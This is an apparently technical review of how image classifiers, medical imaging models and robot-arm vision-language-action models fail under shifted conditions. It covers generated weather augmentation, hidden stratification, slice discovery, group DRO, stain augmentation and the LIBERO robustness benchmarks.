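| Ordinary | No generator | 52.0% |
| Random sampling | ImageNet-C | 62.2% |
| Random sampling | CURE-TSR | 74.5% |

The improvement was less than half as large on snow images from ImageNet-C, which came from a different program. A developer whose generator has learnt one kind of snow would probably see a similar drop in improvement when the snow on the road looks different.

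In a third experiment, the generator learnt ImageNet-C's snow from ten categories of object, and the classifier was trained and tested on 50 others. Accuracy in snow rose from 20.9% to 31.1%, so the generator could add snow to objects it had never seen. AugMix scored 1.1% on the same test, below the 2% expected from guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that AugMix helps with all the ImageNet-C corruptions, so the training run probably failed here.

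These experiments provide evidence about heavier snow, snow from another source and snow on new objects. None of them trains a generator on snow and then tests the classifier in rain, so they don't show how well the classifier handles a type of weather absent from the generator's training data.

### Eight training methods compared

Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, compared eight training methods on CURE-TSR. They trained a small four-layer classifier on 19,610 clear images, each reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, and tested it on 3,334 images at each severity of snow and rain. They repeated every training run five times. The generators had learnt the same snow and rain that appear in the tests.

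The baselines were ordinary training, AugMix, and adversarial training with pixel changes of up to 8/255. The other methods were the three from Robey and colleagues, with ten samples for worst-of-k and ten steps for gradient search, and two hybrids that begin gradient search from a random sample or from the worst of ten. At severity 5, with generators also set to severity 5, the main results were:

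| Training | Accuracy, snow | Accuracy, rain | Calibration error, snow | Calibration error, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Below 70% | 57.9% | Above 30% | Above 30% |
| Pixel-level adversarial | Below 70% | 54.0% | Above 30% | Above 30% |
| AugMix | About 55% | 29.7% | 32% | 54.6% |
| Random sampling | 76.1% | 59.2% | About 20% | 20–22% |
| Worst of ten | 76.2% | 59.5% | About 20% | 20–22% |
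| Gradient search | 75.8% | 62.8% | About 20% | 20.6% |

The choice of method hardly matters in mild snow. At severity 2, the hybrid that starts from the worst of ten scored 97.2%, and pixel-level adversarial training scored 96.6%. But in heavy snow, the generators help considerably. In heavy rain, random sampling and worst-of-ten beat ordinary training by less than two percentage points, though their confidence is more realistic.

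Setting the generator to severity 2 worked better for heavy rain, raising accuracy on severity 5 rain to 66.1% with random sampling and 70.2% with gradient search. But in heavy snow, worst-of-ten did two to three points better with the generator at severity 5. This may be because the generator's heaviest rain hides so much of the sign that the classifier has little left to learn from, but the experiment does not test this. A developer would have to choose the setting on separate data, because choosing it from the test results would inflate the final score.

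The baselines could have been stronger. Kireev and colleagues had found that the 8/255 limit does not help with corruptions, while a smaller one does, at least on CIFAR-10-C. AugMix ran without its consistency penalty, which had improved its results on CIFAR-10-C. Unlike the generators, it also had no examples of the test weather. The comparison is good evidence that examples of a condition help a model handle it, but weaker evidence on whether a learnt generator beats a well-tuned general method. In earlier work on brightness and contrast, which are easy to alter by formula, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues had found AugMix at least as accurate as the generator methods.

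Gradient search takes the most computing, followed by worst-of-ten and then random sampling. Gradient search runs the generator ten times per image, while random sampling runs it once. Pixel-level adversarial training also takes ten steps, but it was faster than random sampling, presumably because the generator is much larger than the classifier. The extra computing is needed only in training, since the classifier runs without the generator in the vehicle and is equally fast whichever method trained it.

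Martínez-Martínez and colleagues recommend random sampling as a method that needs less computation than gradient search, with no statistically significant loss of performance. Their figures support this for snow but not for rain. In snow, the two methods differed in accuracy by 0.3 points (95% confidence interval −1.3 to 1.9). In rain, with both methods at their best setting, gradient search was 4.1 points more accurate (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 7.2).

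### Confidence in heavy weather

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. To measure the expected calibration error, researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and calculate

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a model classifies 100 signs. For 60 of them its average confidence is 90%, but it gets only 70% right. For the other 40 its confidence is 60% and it gets 55% right. The error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14%.

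The generator methods cut the calibration error in severe weather by about a third or more, but the remaining error of 20% is still high. If all of that error is overconfidence, a model that is right 76% of the time has an average confidence of 96%, so a run-time monitor with a 90% threshold would miss many mistakes.

Developers can also adjust a model's confidence after training. Temperature rescaling divides all its class scores by one number, which makes the probabilities less extreme without changing the predicted class. On CIFAR-10-C, Kireev and colleagues found that rescaling alone reduced the calibration error from 16.6% to 11.3%. Adversarial training with changes of up to 1/255 reduced it to 10.8%, and the two together reduced it to 6.7%.

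Engineers need to consider calibration together with accuracy, because a model with a low calibration error can still be useless. For example, if all classes are equally common, a model that gives every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell signs apart.

### When the generator changes the sign

A generated image keeps the label of the original, which is correct only if the generator has not changed the sign's meaning. If the generator changes a speed limit of 100 to 10, the classifier learns to classify 10 as 100. Worst-of-k and gradient search can worsen this problem because they search for images with a high loss, and a sign that no longer matches its label is likely to have one.

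This might partly explain a result from Robey and colleagues on photographs of house numbers. When they increased the gradient search from one step to ten, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 75.7%. They suggest that a longer search finds more challenging lighting, but altered digits could also lower accuracy.

Newer image generators still get digits wrong. In *Structured-Prior-Guided Diffusion Inpainting with Physical Consistency for Traffic Sign Augmentation*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested systems that repaint the signs in street photographs. FLUX.1 Fill, a general-purpose model with 12 billion parameters, got all the characters right in 44.2% of cases. Their own system, which receives a standard drawing of the sign along with its colours and position, did so in 91.1%. Repainting a sign is harder than adding snow to one, so a weather generator may make fewer such mistakes. Developers can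 find altered digits with text-recognition software, which Li and colleagues used to score their results, but the software may be less reliable on signs in heavy snow.

Robey and colleagues found that training with better generators makes classifiers more robust. They saved copies of a generator at eight points in its training, from 10 steps to 4,000, and trained a classifier with each. The earliest copy produced noise and gave almost no benefit, but the gains grew with later copies. The researchers acknowledge that a generator's images are not guaranteed to match real conditions.

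### Generated weather and real weather

A generator needs examples of the condition, but they can come from another dataset. *AutoAWG* (2026) describes a system that learns fog and snow from other data and adds them realistically to videos from nuScenes, a driving dataset that contains neither. This helps developers whose own recordings all come from a mild climate, but it doesn't help them prepare for a condition that nobody has recorded or simulated.

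Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, compared training on generated bad weather with training on real bad weather. They trained a generator almost entirely on images from a driving simulator and used it to add bad weather to real, clear photographs. They then tested models on real photographs of clear weather, fog, rain, snow and night. In object detection, a model trained with the generator's images had an average precision of 33.0%, compared with 32.5% for one trained with hand-written alterations such as blur and colour shifts, and 36.4% for one trained on real bad-weather photographs.

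A second test measured how well a model labels every pixel of a scene as road, car, sign and so on. The scores below are the overlap between predicted and true regions as a percentage of their combined area, averaged over classes:

| Images added to clear photographs | Snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.97 | 78.65 |
| Hand-written alterations | 77.79 | 79.51 |
| Hand-written and generated | 77.85 | 78.98 |
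| Real bad weather | 82.54 | 82.35 |

Adding generated images to the hand-written alterations barely increased the gain in snow and slightly reduced it in rain. Real photographs raised the score by about four to six points. Some of that gain may come from the new streets and vehicles in the real photographs, whereas the generated images reuse the scenes in the clear photographs.

The generator was trained on almost no images of real bad weather, whereas the generators in the CURE-TSR experiments were trained on the same artificial snow and rain used in the tests. This may be why the gains here were so much smaller. A developer who can get photographs of real snow, even unlabelled ones, should use them to train the generator, and keep some labelled ones to test the finished classifier.

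## Medical images from new hospitals

In medical imaging, developers often don't anticipate the conditions that affect a model's performance, such as the marker a radiographer puts in the corner of an X-ray, or a tube that shows a patient has already had treatment. Developers can collect photographs of a condition they expect, such as snow, but they tend to learn about these unexpected conditions from a model's mistakes.

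### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai, and also tested them on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. They measured the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

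| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both systems has an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test set, far higher than on either system alone, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH. At those rates, about 91.5% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set come from Mount Sinai, but only about 20% of the other X-rays do. Suppose a model ignores the lungs and gives every Mount Sinai X-ray the same high score and every NIH X-ray the same low score. A random X-ray with pneumonia then outscores a random X-ray without it 0.915 × 0.80 = 73% of the time and ties 25% of the time. Counting ties as half, the AUC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured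 0.861 for a model of this kind.

A network trained to tell the hospitals apart was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It used the metal markers that show left and right, but most other regions of an X-ray also revealed which hospital the image came from.

To test whether pneumonia models exploit this, Zech and colleagues built training sets from Mount Sinai and NIH images that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on the combined test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the combined set and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

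The problem remains even when a model is trained and tested at a single hospital. A network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The researchers later found that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that one department stored its images with black and white reversed.

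The evidence on the size of the drop is weaker. Performance was significantly worse at an outside hospital in three of five comparisons, but the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the study could have missed a drop in the other two. In Indiana, the model trained on both systems had the highest AUC of the three, so pooling the data did not obviously make the model worse there. However, pooling did make the internal test score a poor predictor of the model's performance elsewhere.

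### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A model can also rely on a feature that is the same at every hospital. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in X-rays from the NIH. Its overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. After labelling the drains, the team found an AUC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

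Drains appeared in 80% of the pneumothorax cases, so the overall figure mostly reflects patients who were already being treated. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, so patients without a drain most need the model to work. A test at another hospital might not reveal the fault because, as Zech and colleagues point out, a model that exploits common medical practice may generalise well and still be of little clinical use.

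Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification, meaning that a class such as "pneumothorax" contains subgroups that the labels do not distinguish. It can occur without a shortcut like the drain. A hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994 detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones.

They describe three ways to look for such subgroups. Experts can list every subgroup they consider important and label the test images by subgroup, but this covers only the subgroups they think of. Experts can also look for patterns in the model's mistakes, as the radiologist did with the drains, but they may miss a rare subgroup. Finally, an algorithm can group the images and flag groups with many errors.

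The third approach was to treat the numbers in the network's last hidden layer as a vector for each image, and to group nearby vectors using k-means, a standard clustering method. Drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. On X-rays of arms and legs, the same method failed to separate the subgroups a radiologist had identified.

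### From clusters to descriptions

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a more elaborate version that also describes each cluster in words. It has three steps.

1. *Embed.* A network like CLIP turns each image into a vector z, and can turn a phrase into a vector in the same space.
2. *Cluster.* The algorithm looks for clusters of images that have similar vectors and similar errors. It fits them by maximising the sum, over all images, of

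   log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(z | Sⱼ) · [P(y | Sⱼ) · P(ŷ | Sⱼ)]^γ,

   where Sⱼ is cluster j, y the correct label and ŷ the model's prediction. A larger γ gives more weight to grouping the same kind of error, such as missed cases, and less to visual similarity.
3. *Describe.* The algorithm subtracts the average vector of the whole class from the average vector of the cluster, and picks the phrase that best matches the difference.

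Without the subtraction, the best match would often be the name of the disease. Suppose the average vector is (0.8, 0.6) for a failing cluster and (0.8, 0.1) for pneumothorax images in general. The phrase "collapsed lung" has the vector (1, 0), and "portable scanner" has (0.2, 0.9). Multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products gives the cluster a score of 0.80 with "collapsed lung" and 0.70 with "portable scanner". Subtracting the general average from the cluster's average leaves (0, 0.5), which scores 0 with "collapsed lung" and 0.45 with "portable scanner".

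Eyuboglu and colleagues set up 1,235 tests of Domino, each with a known weakness for it to find. Domino found 36% of the weaknesses, while earlier methods found at most 23%. The researchers warn that such a tool can give developers a false sense of security because it misses many failures. On everyday photographs, when the weakness was a shortcut like the chest drain, Domino did worse than simply sorting images by correct label and prediction.

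Newer methods use the written records that accompany medical images. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compares the average vector of the images a classifier gets right with that of the images it gets wrong. It retrieves the 100 sentences from radiology reports that best match the difference, then prompts a language model, GPT-4o, to suggest what the classifier might be relying on. For pneumothorax, many of the sentences mentioned chest tubes. It then checks each suggestion by comparing the error rate on images that seem to lack the feature with the rate for the whole class. The language model receives only text, so it can miss a feature that neither the reports nor the image files' metadata mention.

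Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, tested which records help most. They trained chest X-ray classifiers with three deliberate weaknesses: a link between medical devices and the label, a shortage of side-view X-rays, and wrong labels on some front-view X-rays. The scores are the proportion of the top ten images in the best cluster that belong to the affected subgroup:

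| Information used | Devices | Side views | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Metadata | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Reports and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| Images and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| All errors, without clustering | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

Clustering by metadata did best on side views because the metadata records the view, but on wrong labels it did much worse than not clustering at all. An expert also has to check the descriptions. When describing the front-view weakness, for example, the method kept returning "portable", which looks irrelevant unless the reader knows that portable machines take front-view X-rays.

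All these methods depend on the vectors containing whatever causes the errors. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue that a classifier's vectors may not contain it, because networks learn to discard details such as sensor noise. They instead cluster X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail each contains. The AUC varied more between these clusters than between random groups of the same sizes and label proportions, in some cases nearly twice as much. This method finds images on which the model is unreliable, but a doctor can't tell from the amounts of fine and coarse detail what is unusual about them.

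### How false discoveries arise

A search through enough subgroups will find some that look bad by chance. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) calculates that if a model works equally well on 20 subgroups and an analyst tests each at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), assuming the tests are independent. *SubROC* (2025), a method for finding subgroups in tables of data, guards against such false alarms by searching one half of the data and testing the subgroups it finds on the other. It compares each subgroup with 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance, then corrects for the number of subgroups tested.

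Clustering images by error can also lead reviewers to see a weakness the model doesn't have. Suppose a model misses 10% of pneumothorax cases, and the same share (20 of 200) of those in patients with pacemakers. An algorithm that looks for similar images with many errors might group 25 of the pacemaker images, including 15 of the 20 misses. The cluster has an error rate of 60% and every image in it shows a pacemaker, so a reviewer could easily conclude that pacemakers cause the errors. But the model would still miss only 10% of pneumothorax cases in new patients with pacemakers.

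In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured how often people draw wrong conclusions of this kind. They showed 15 computer science students clusters of everyday photographs and asked them to describe where the model fails. They collected other photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points below its average for that type of object. Of the 136 descriptions they could test, 51% were correct. The figure was 73% for clusters from Domino, 49% for those from another algorithm, PlaneSpot, and 35% for random errors.

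Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when a cluster was easy to describe. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all the algorithms' clusters. Three students saw each cluster, and for most clusters they did not all give the same description. A radiologist might do better with X-rays than the students did with photographs, but would still need to test the description on new images.

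A real difference can also be attributed to the wrong cause. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined a known gap between men and women in pneumothorax detection. The gap was statistically significant in the original data, but not after the researchers balanced the proportion of men and women with chest drains, so it was largely due to differences in treatment rather than sex. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly compares demographic groups after giving each the same mix of findings and labels. It also repeats its main test on X-rays in which a radiologist has outlined each pneumothorax, because labels extracted automatically from reports can be wrong.

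### Tissue slides from five hospitals

Camelyon17, part of the WILDS collection, is a common test of remedies. It consists of small patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and the task is to decide whether the centre of each patch contains breast cancer. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the training set has 302,436 patches from only 30 slides, ten from each of three hospitals. The test set has 85,054 patches from ten slides at a fourth hospital. Developers use slides from a fifth to choose settings.

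Hospitals prepare and scan their slides differently, so the colours vary. Koh and colleagues found that a network with ordinary training correctly judged whether a patch of a slide contained cancer for 93.2% of new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% of patches from a hospital not used in training. Half of the patches contain cancer, so guessing would score 50%.

Some of the drop might have occurred even on new slides from the same hospitals, because the 93.2% was measured on patches from the 30 slides used in training. High accuracy is possible on the unseen hospital's slides, since later methods exceed 90% on them.

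### Training on the worst hospital

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is the standard way to train on the worst group. It chooses the model parameters θ by

min_θ max_g L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss on group g, here one of the training hospitals. Robey and colleagues' snow training has the same form, but takes the maximum over generated versions of each photograph.

Suppose that 90% of the training patches come from hospital A and 10% from hospital B, and that there are two candidate models:

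| | Loss at A | Loss at B | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Model 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Ordinary training selects model 1, and group DRO selects model 2. The group DRO algorithm gives each hospital a weight and adjusts it during training. A common rule multiplies each weight by e^(ηL), where L is the hospital's loss and η sets the speed of adjustment, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Starting from equal weights with η = 1, the losses of model 1 would change the weights to 40% for A and 60% for B, so the next training step would put more emphasis on B.

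A model's average loss over a mixture of hospitals is highest when every patch comes from the hospital where its loss is highest. Model 2's average loss therefore cannot exceed 0.30, whatever the mixture, as long as its loss at each hospital stays the same. This limit does not apply to hospital C, where model 2 could have a loss of 0.70.

The results on Camelyon17 fit this limitation. Koh and colleagues compared group DRO with ordinary training and two methods that try to make the network's internal features similar across hospitals:

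| Training | Accuracy at the unseen hospital | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.3% | 6.4 |
| Group DRO | 68.4% | 7.3 |
| IRM (one final classifier should suit all hospitals) | 64.2% | 8.1 |
| CORAL (features should have the same averages and correlations) | 59.5% | 7.7 |

These figures show no benefit from group DRO over ordinary training. Group DRO scored lower, but the difference is too small compared with the variation between runs to show that it is worse. When Koh and colleagues tuned every method on the same kind of validation data, taken from outside the training distribution, ordinary training scored best on eight of the ten WILDS datasets.

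Group DRO's clear success was on a dataset of online comments, where it raised accuracy on the worst group from 56.0% to 70.0%. Each group was a combination of label and demographic identity that also appeared in the training data, and the method is designed for such groups. In medicine, it may therefore work better for a known subgroup, such as pneumothorax patients without a drain, than for an unseen hospital.

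It also needs someone to label the groups. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this by using each suggestion from the language model to label images automatically. They retrain the classifier's last layer on a balanced set for each suspected feature and pick the version that best matches each new image. If a suggestion is false, the balancing addresses a problem that does not exist.

### Varying the stain

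Data augmentation has worked better on tissue slides. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) that augmentation should randomise the features that differ between hospitals for reasons unrelated to disease, and preserve the useful ones. Pathologists usually stain tissue with haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most other material pink. Stain colour jitter separates an image into these two stains, randomly changes each one, and recombines them, which leaves the cells' shapes unchanged and the label correct.

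With this augmentation, accuracy at the unseen hospital was 90.5%, while the best of the other methods that Gao and colleagues compared reached 75.3%. Those methods included general augmentations, some of which can damage the evidence. For example, blending two patches mixes the shapes of their cells.

A network that ignored every feature that varied between hospitals would lose some information about the cancer itself. Nearly half of the patients at one of the training hospitals had later-stage cancer, while most at the other two had an earlier stage, and the stage affects how tumours look.

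Gao and colleagues analyse the trade-off in a linear model with unlimited images from D hospitals. Let p be the number of features that vary between hospitals, and let C be the extra error from ignoring all of them. When D is less than p, ordinary training has an expected extra error at new hospitals of at least

C(1 − D/p).

With three hospitals and 30 varying features, this is 0.9C. Three more hospitals would lower it to 0.8C, but more images from the original three would not lower it. General augmentations such as flipping have the same limit, because they do not change the features that differ between hospitals. Removing all the varying features gives an extra error of C. Targeted augmentation removes only the misleading ones, so the model needs only enough hospitals to learn from the useful ones. The theory explains why the number of hospitals can matter more than the number of images.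 However, real networks are not linear, and three hospitals may be too few for the theory's guarantee to apply.

Researchers will readily think to vary stain, but they may not think of a scanner that reverses black and white. Strong augmentation depends less on knowing how hospitals differ. *Augment like there's no tomorrow* (2022) introduces StrongAugment, which produces much more varied images than the usual methods. In one comparison, the researchers varied the intensity of the two stains. Networks trained with StrongAugment kept their performance on all the datasets, while those trained with two common methods, RandAugment and TrivialAugment, quickly became no better than guessing. This is good evidence that StrongAugment helps with changes in stain intensity, but it does not show that the method helps with hospital differences unrelated to colour.

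Starting from a stronger model can help even more than augmentation. Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned a large version of CLIP on Camelyon17, which scored 96.0% at the unseen hospital without stain jitter and 97.1% with it. All these results come from the same ten test slides, so they don't show how much accuracy would vary across many new hospitals.

### Pathology models that encode the hospital

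Many developers now start from a pathology foundation model, a large network trained on many tissue images. It turns each image into a vector, and the developer trains a small classifier on these vectors. If the vectors encode the hospital as well as the disease, the classifier can learn the same shortcut as the pneumonia model.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models that turn pathology images into vectors, and found that the vectors from all ten strongly encode which hospital an image came from. It was easier to predict the hospital from the vectors than the tissue or cancer type. When a classifier got the cancer type wrong, the cause was often other images from the same hospital that showed a different type.

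The study introduced a robustness index that compares biological similarity with hospital similarity among an image's nearest neighbours. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes PathoROB, a later benchmark that applies such an index to 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. Neighbours of the same class from another hospital raise the index, and neighbours of another class from the same hospital lower it. With six of the first kind and two of the second, the index would be 6/8 = 0.75.

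*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a prostate cancer benchmark, summarises Kömen and colleagues' tests of 20 models. Scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692). Standardising the stain colours and then correcting the vectors for differences between hospitals did not eliminate the drops in performance.

Further training has since raised the scores. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching images together and pushes others apart. Every model's index rose to around 0.9, with gains of between 0.048 and 0.366, the largest for the models that had started lowest. On one of the three PathoROB datasets, neighbouring images became slightly less likely to belong to the same class, so the extra robustness may come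 with a small loss of diagnostic information.

A high index also describes only the vectors, not a classifier trained on them. Developers still need to test the classifier on patients from other hospitals and on subgroups such as patients without a chest drain.

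## Robot arms in altered scenes

A model that controls a robot arm can learn shortcuts too. If a tin of soup stood in the same place in every training example, the model can succeed by reaching for that place without recognising the tin. Researchers found this behaviour in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup", into arm movements.

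These models run in a loop. At each step the model receives new camera images, the instruction and often the arm's joint positions, and it outputs the next few movements. These movements change the next images, so a small early error can grow. Researchers therefore report a success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task.

### Why scores on LIBERO were so high

Most developers test these models on LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks. *LIBERO* (2023) introduced the set to study how robots transfer knowledge between tasks, not to measure robustness. Developers usually test on 40 of the tasks, in four suites called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. By 2025, many models succeeded in over 95% of attempts.

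Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *LIBERO-PRO* why this was weak evidence of robustness. Each test task has the same instruction, objects, background and goal as a training task. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice, so a model can pass by repeating memorised movements.

When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further or changed the task, models' scores fell from above 90% to almost zero. The newer model π0.5 tolerated about twice as much displacement as OpenVLA and π0 before it failed completely. When the researchers removed the target object, the arm still reached for the object's usual place and grasped at the air.

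### Seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem in more detail by testing ten models while varying one of seven conditions at a time. The last column below shows the average drop in success rate across the ten models.

| Condition | What varied | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Distance up to doubled, position moved 15–75° around the scene, direction turned 2–10° | 62 |
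| Robot's start | Joint angles changed by 0.1 to 0.5 | 60 |
| Sensor noise | Four kinds of blur, and fog, at five strengths | 40 |
| Object layout | Extra objects added, or the target moved and turned | 30 |
| Light | Colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 30 |
| Wording | Irrelevant details, descriptions in place of names, more complex reasoning | 25 |
| Background | Textures of the room and work surface | 23 |

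The averages hide large differences between models. These are the success rates of six of them, in per cent:

| Model | Unaltered | Camera | Start | Noise | Layout | Light | Wording | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 4.4 | 26.8 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 76.7 | 77.1 | 85.8 | 81.5 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 51.4 | 72.3 | 68.2 | 73.2 | 92.5 |
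| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.4 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 78.5 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 75.8 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 63.3 | 67.7 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 25.3 | 34.3 | 59.1 | 71.8 | 80.0 |

The other four were Nora, WorldVLA, RIPT-VLA and another version of OpenVLA-OFT.

Moving a camera 75° around the scene is a big change, although Fei and colleagues call the changes modest. A factory with a bolted-down camera could exclude camera movement from the robot's operational design domain (ODD). Changes in the arm's starting position are harder to exclude, because an arm may begin a task wherever its last one ended.

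Some of the robustness comes from a second camera on the robot's wrist, which the camera test does not alter. OpenVLA-OFT lost 37 points when the outside camera moved, while the version without a wrist camera lost 79. In another test, three models succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts with the outside camera's image blacked out, but almost never with both images blacked out. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore hides the wrist camera's image in its tests of camera position.

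The layout results support the finding about memorised positions. For five of the models, adding objects to the scene lowered success rates only slightly, but moving the target lowered them sharply.

From this analysis, Fei and colleagues built a benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks. They generated 14,000, removed those that all or most models solved, and graded the rest by how many of four reference models solved them, from level 1 (all four) to level 5 (none). The levels therefore measure how hard the tasks were for those four models, not how much the scene had changed, and the four models score zero at level 5 by definition. An engineer setting a limit on camera movement needs results by angle and distance instead.

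### Models that ignored the instruction

Rewording the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by only 15.6 points. Fei and colleagues considered three explanations: the model understands language well, it picks out keywords, or it ignores the instruction. The keyword explanation seemed unlikely, because some of the rewordings replaced the keywords (for example, "plate" became "flat surface used for holding food") and performance hardly changed.

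To separate the other two explanations, they first gave the model a blank instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite, and its performance dropped significantly only on the Long suite, whose tasks have more steps. They then named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of butter, and counted an attempt as successful only if the robot moved the new object. Success rates fell almost to zero.

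In the recordings examined, the arm carried out the original task and moved the butter. This rules out the possibility that the model scored zero in these cases because it processed the instruction but could not find the tomato sauce. Zhou and colleagues also found that meaningless instructions such as "xxx" produced nearly the same movements as the real ones.

Models can learn to ignore instructions because a LIBERO scene in the training data has only 2.6 tasks on average, so the scene alone is often enough to predict what the robot should do. A test that rewords an instruction without changing its meaning cannot detect this, since a model that ignores all instructions would pass. The test set also needs instructions that should change what the robot does.

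The models ignore language in some tasks but not in others. In the later conference version of *LIBERO-Plus* (2026), OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of tasks in the Object suite when instructions were reworded, but only 53.2% in the Goal suite. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *LIBERO-MOR* that adding a distracting instruction cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 0.4% of its normal level, while other changes of wording cut it to about 65% of that level. A model can thus make little use of an instruction's meaning and still fail because of its wording.

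### Training on generated scenes

The usual remedy in robotics is domain randomisation, which varies simulated scenes so widely that the real world looks like one more variation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector entirely on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. It located real objects to within 1.5 cm, even when other objects partly hid them, and a robot used it to pick objects out of clutter. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) points out that the method relies on the simulated variations covering those of the real world.

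Fei and colleagues applied a similar idea to OpenVLA-OFT. They replayed the recorded movements from LIBERO's training data in altered scenes, kept the attempts that still succeeded, and fine-tuned the model on more than 20,000 of them. These are the success rates on their benchmark:

| Condition | Before | After | Gain (points) | Varied in the new training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6% | 92.8% | 37.2 | Yes |
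| Sensor noise | 78.6% | 89.3% | 10.7 | Yes |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% | 8.9 | Extra objects only |
| Robot's start | 21.7% | 30.3% | 8.6 | No |
| Wording | 81.0% | 85.8% | 4.8 | Yes |
| Background | 91.0% | 93.9% | 2.9 | Yes |
| Light | 92.7% | 94.9% | 2.2 | Yes |
| All | 67.9% | 79.5% | 11.6 | |

The large gain on camera position came from training on very similar views, with cameras 5° around the scene from those used in the test. The other conditions also used new settings of the same kinds of change, such as different textures and noise strengths. The results are good evidence that the model can handle new values of a condition it has trained on. But only the robot's starting position was entirely absent from the new data, and on that condition the model improved somewhat but still failed in 70% of attempts.

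This method replays recorded movements, which limits what it can teach. The movements still complete the task if only the camera moves. If the target or the arm starts somewhere else, they may miss, and the model then needs new demonstrations. Fei and colleagues left out displaced targets because they could not reliably generate successful examples.

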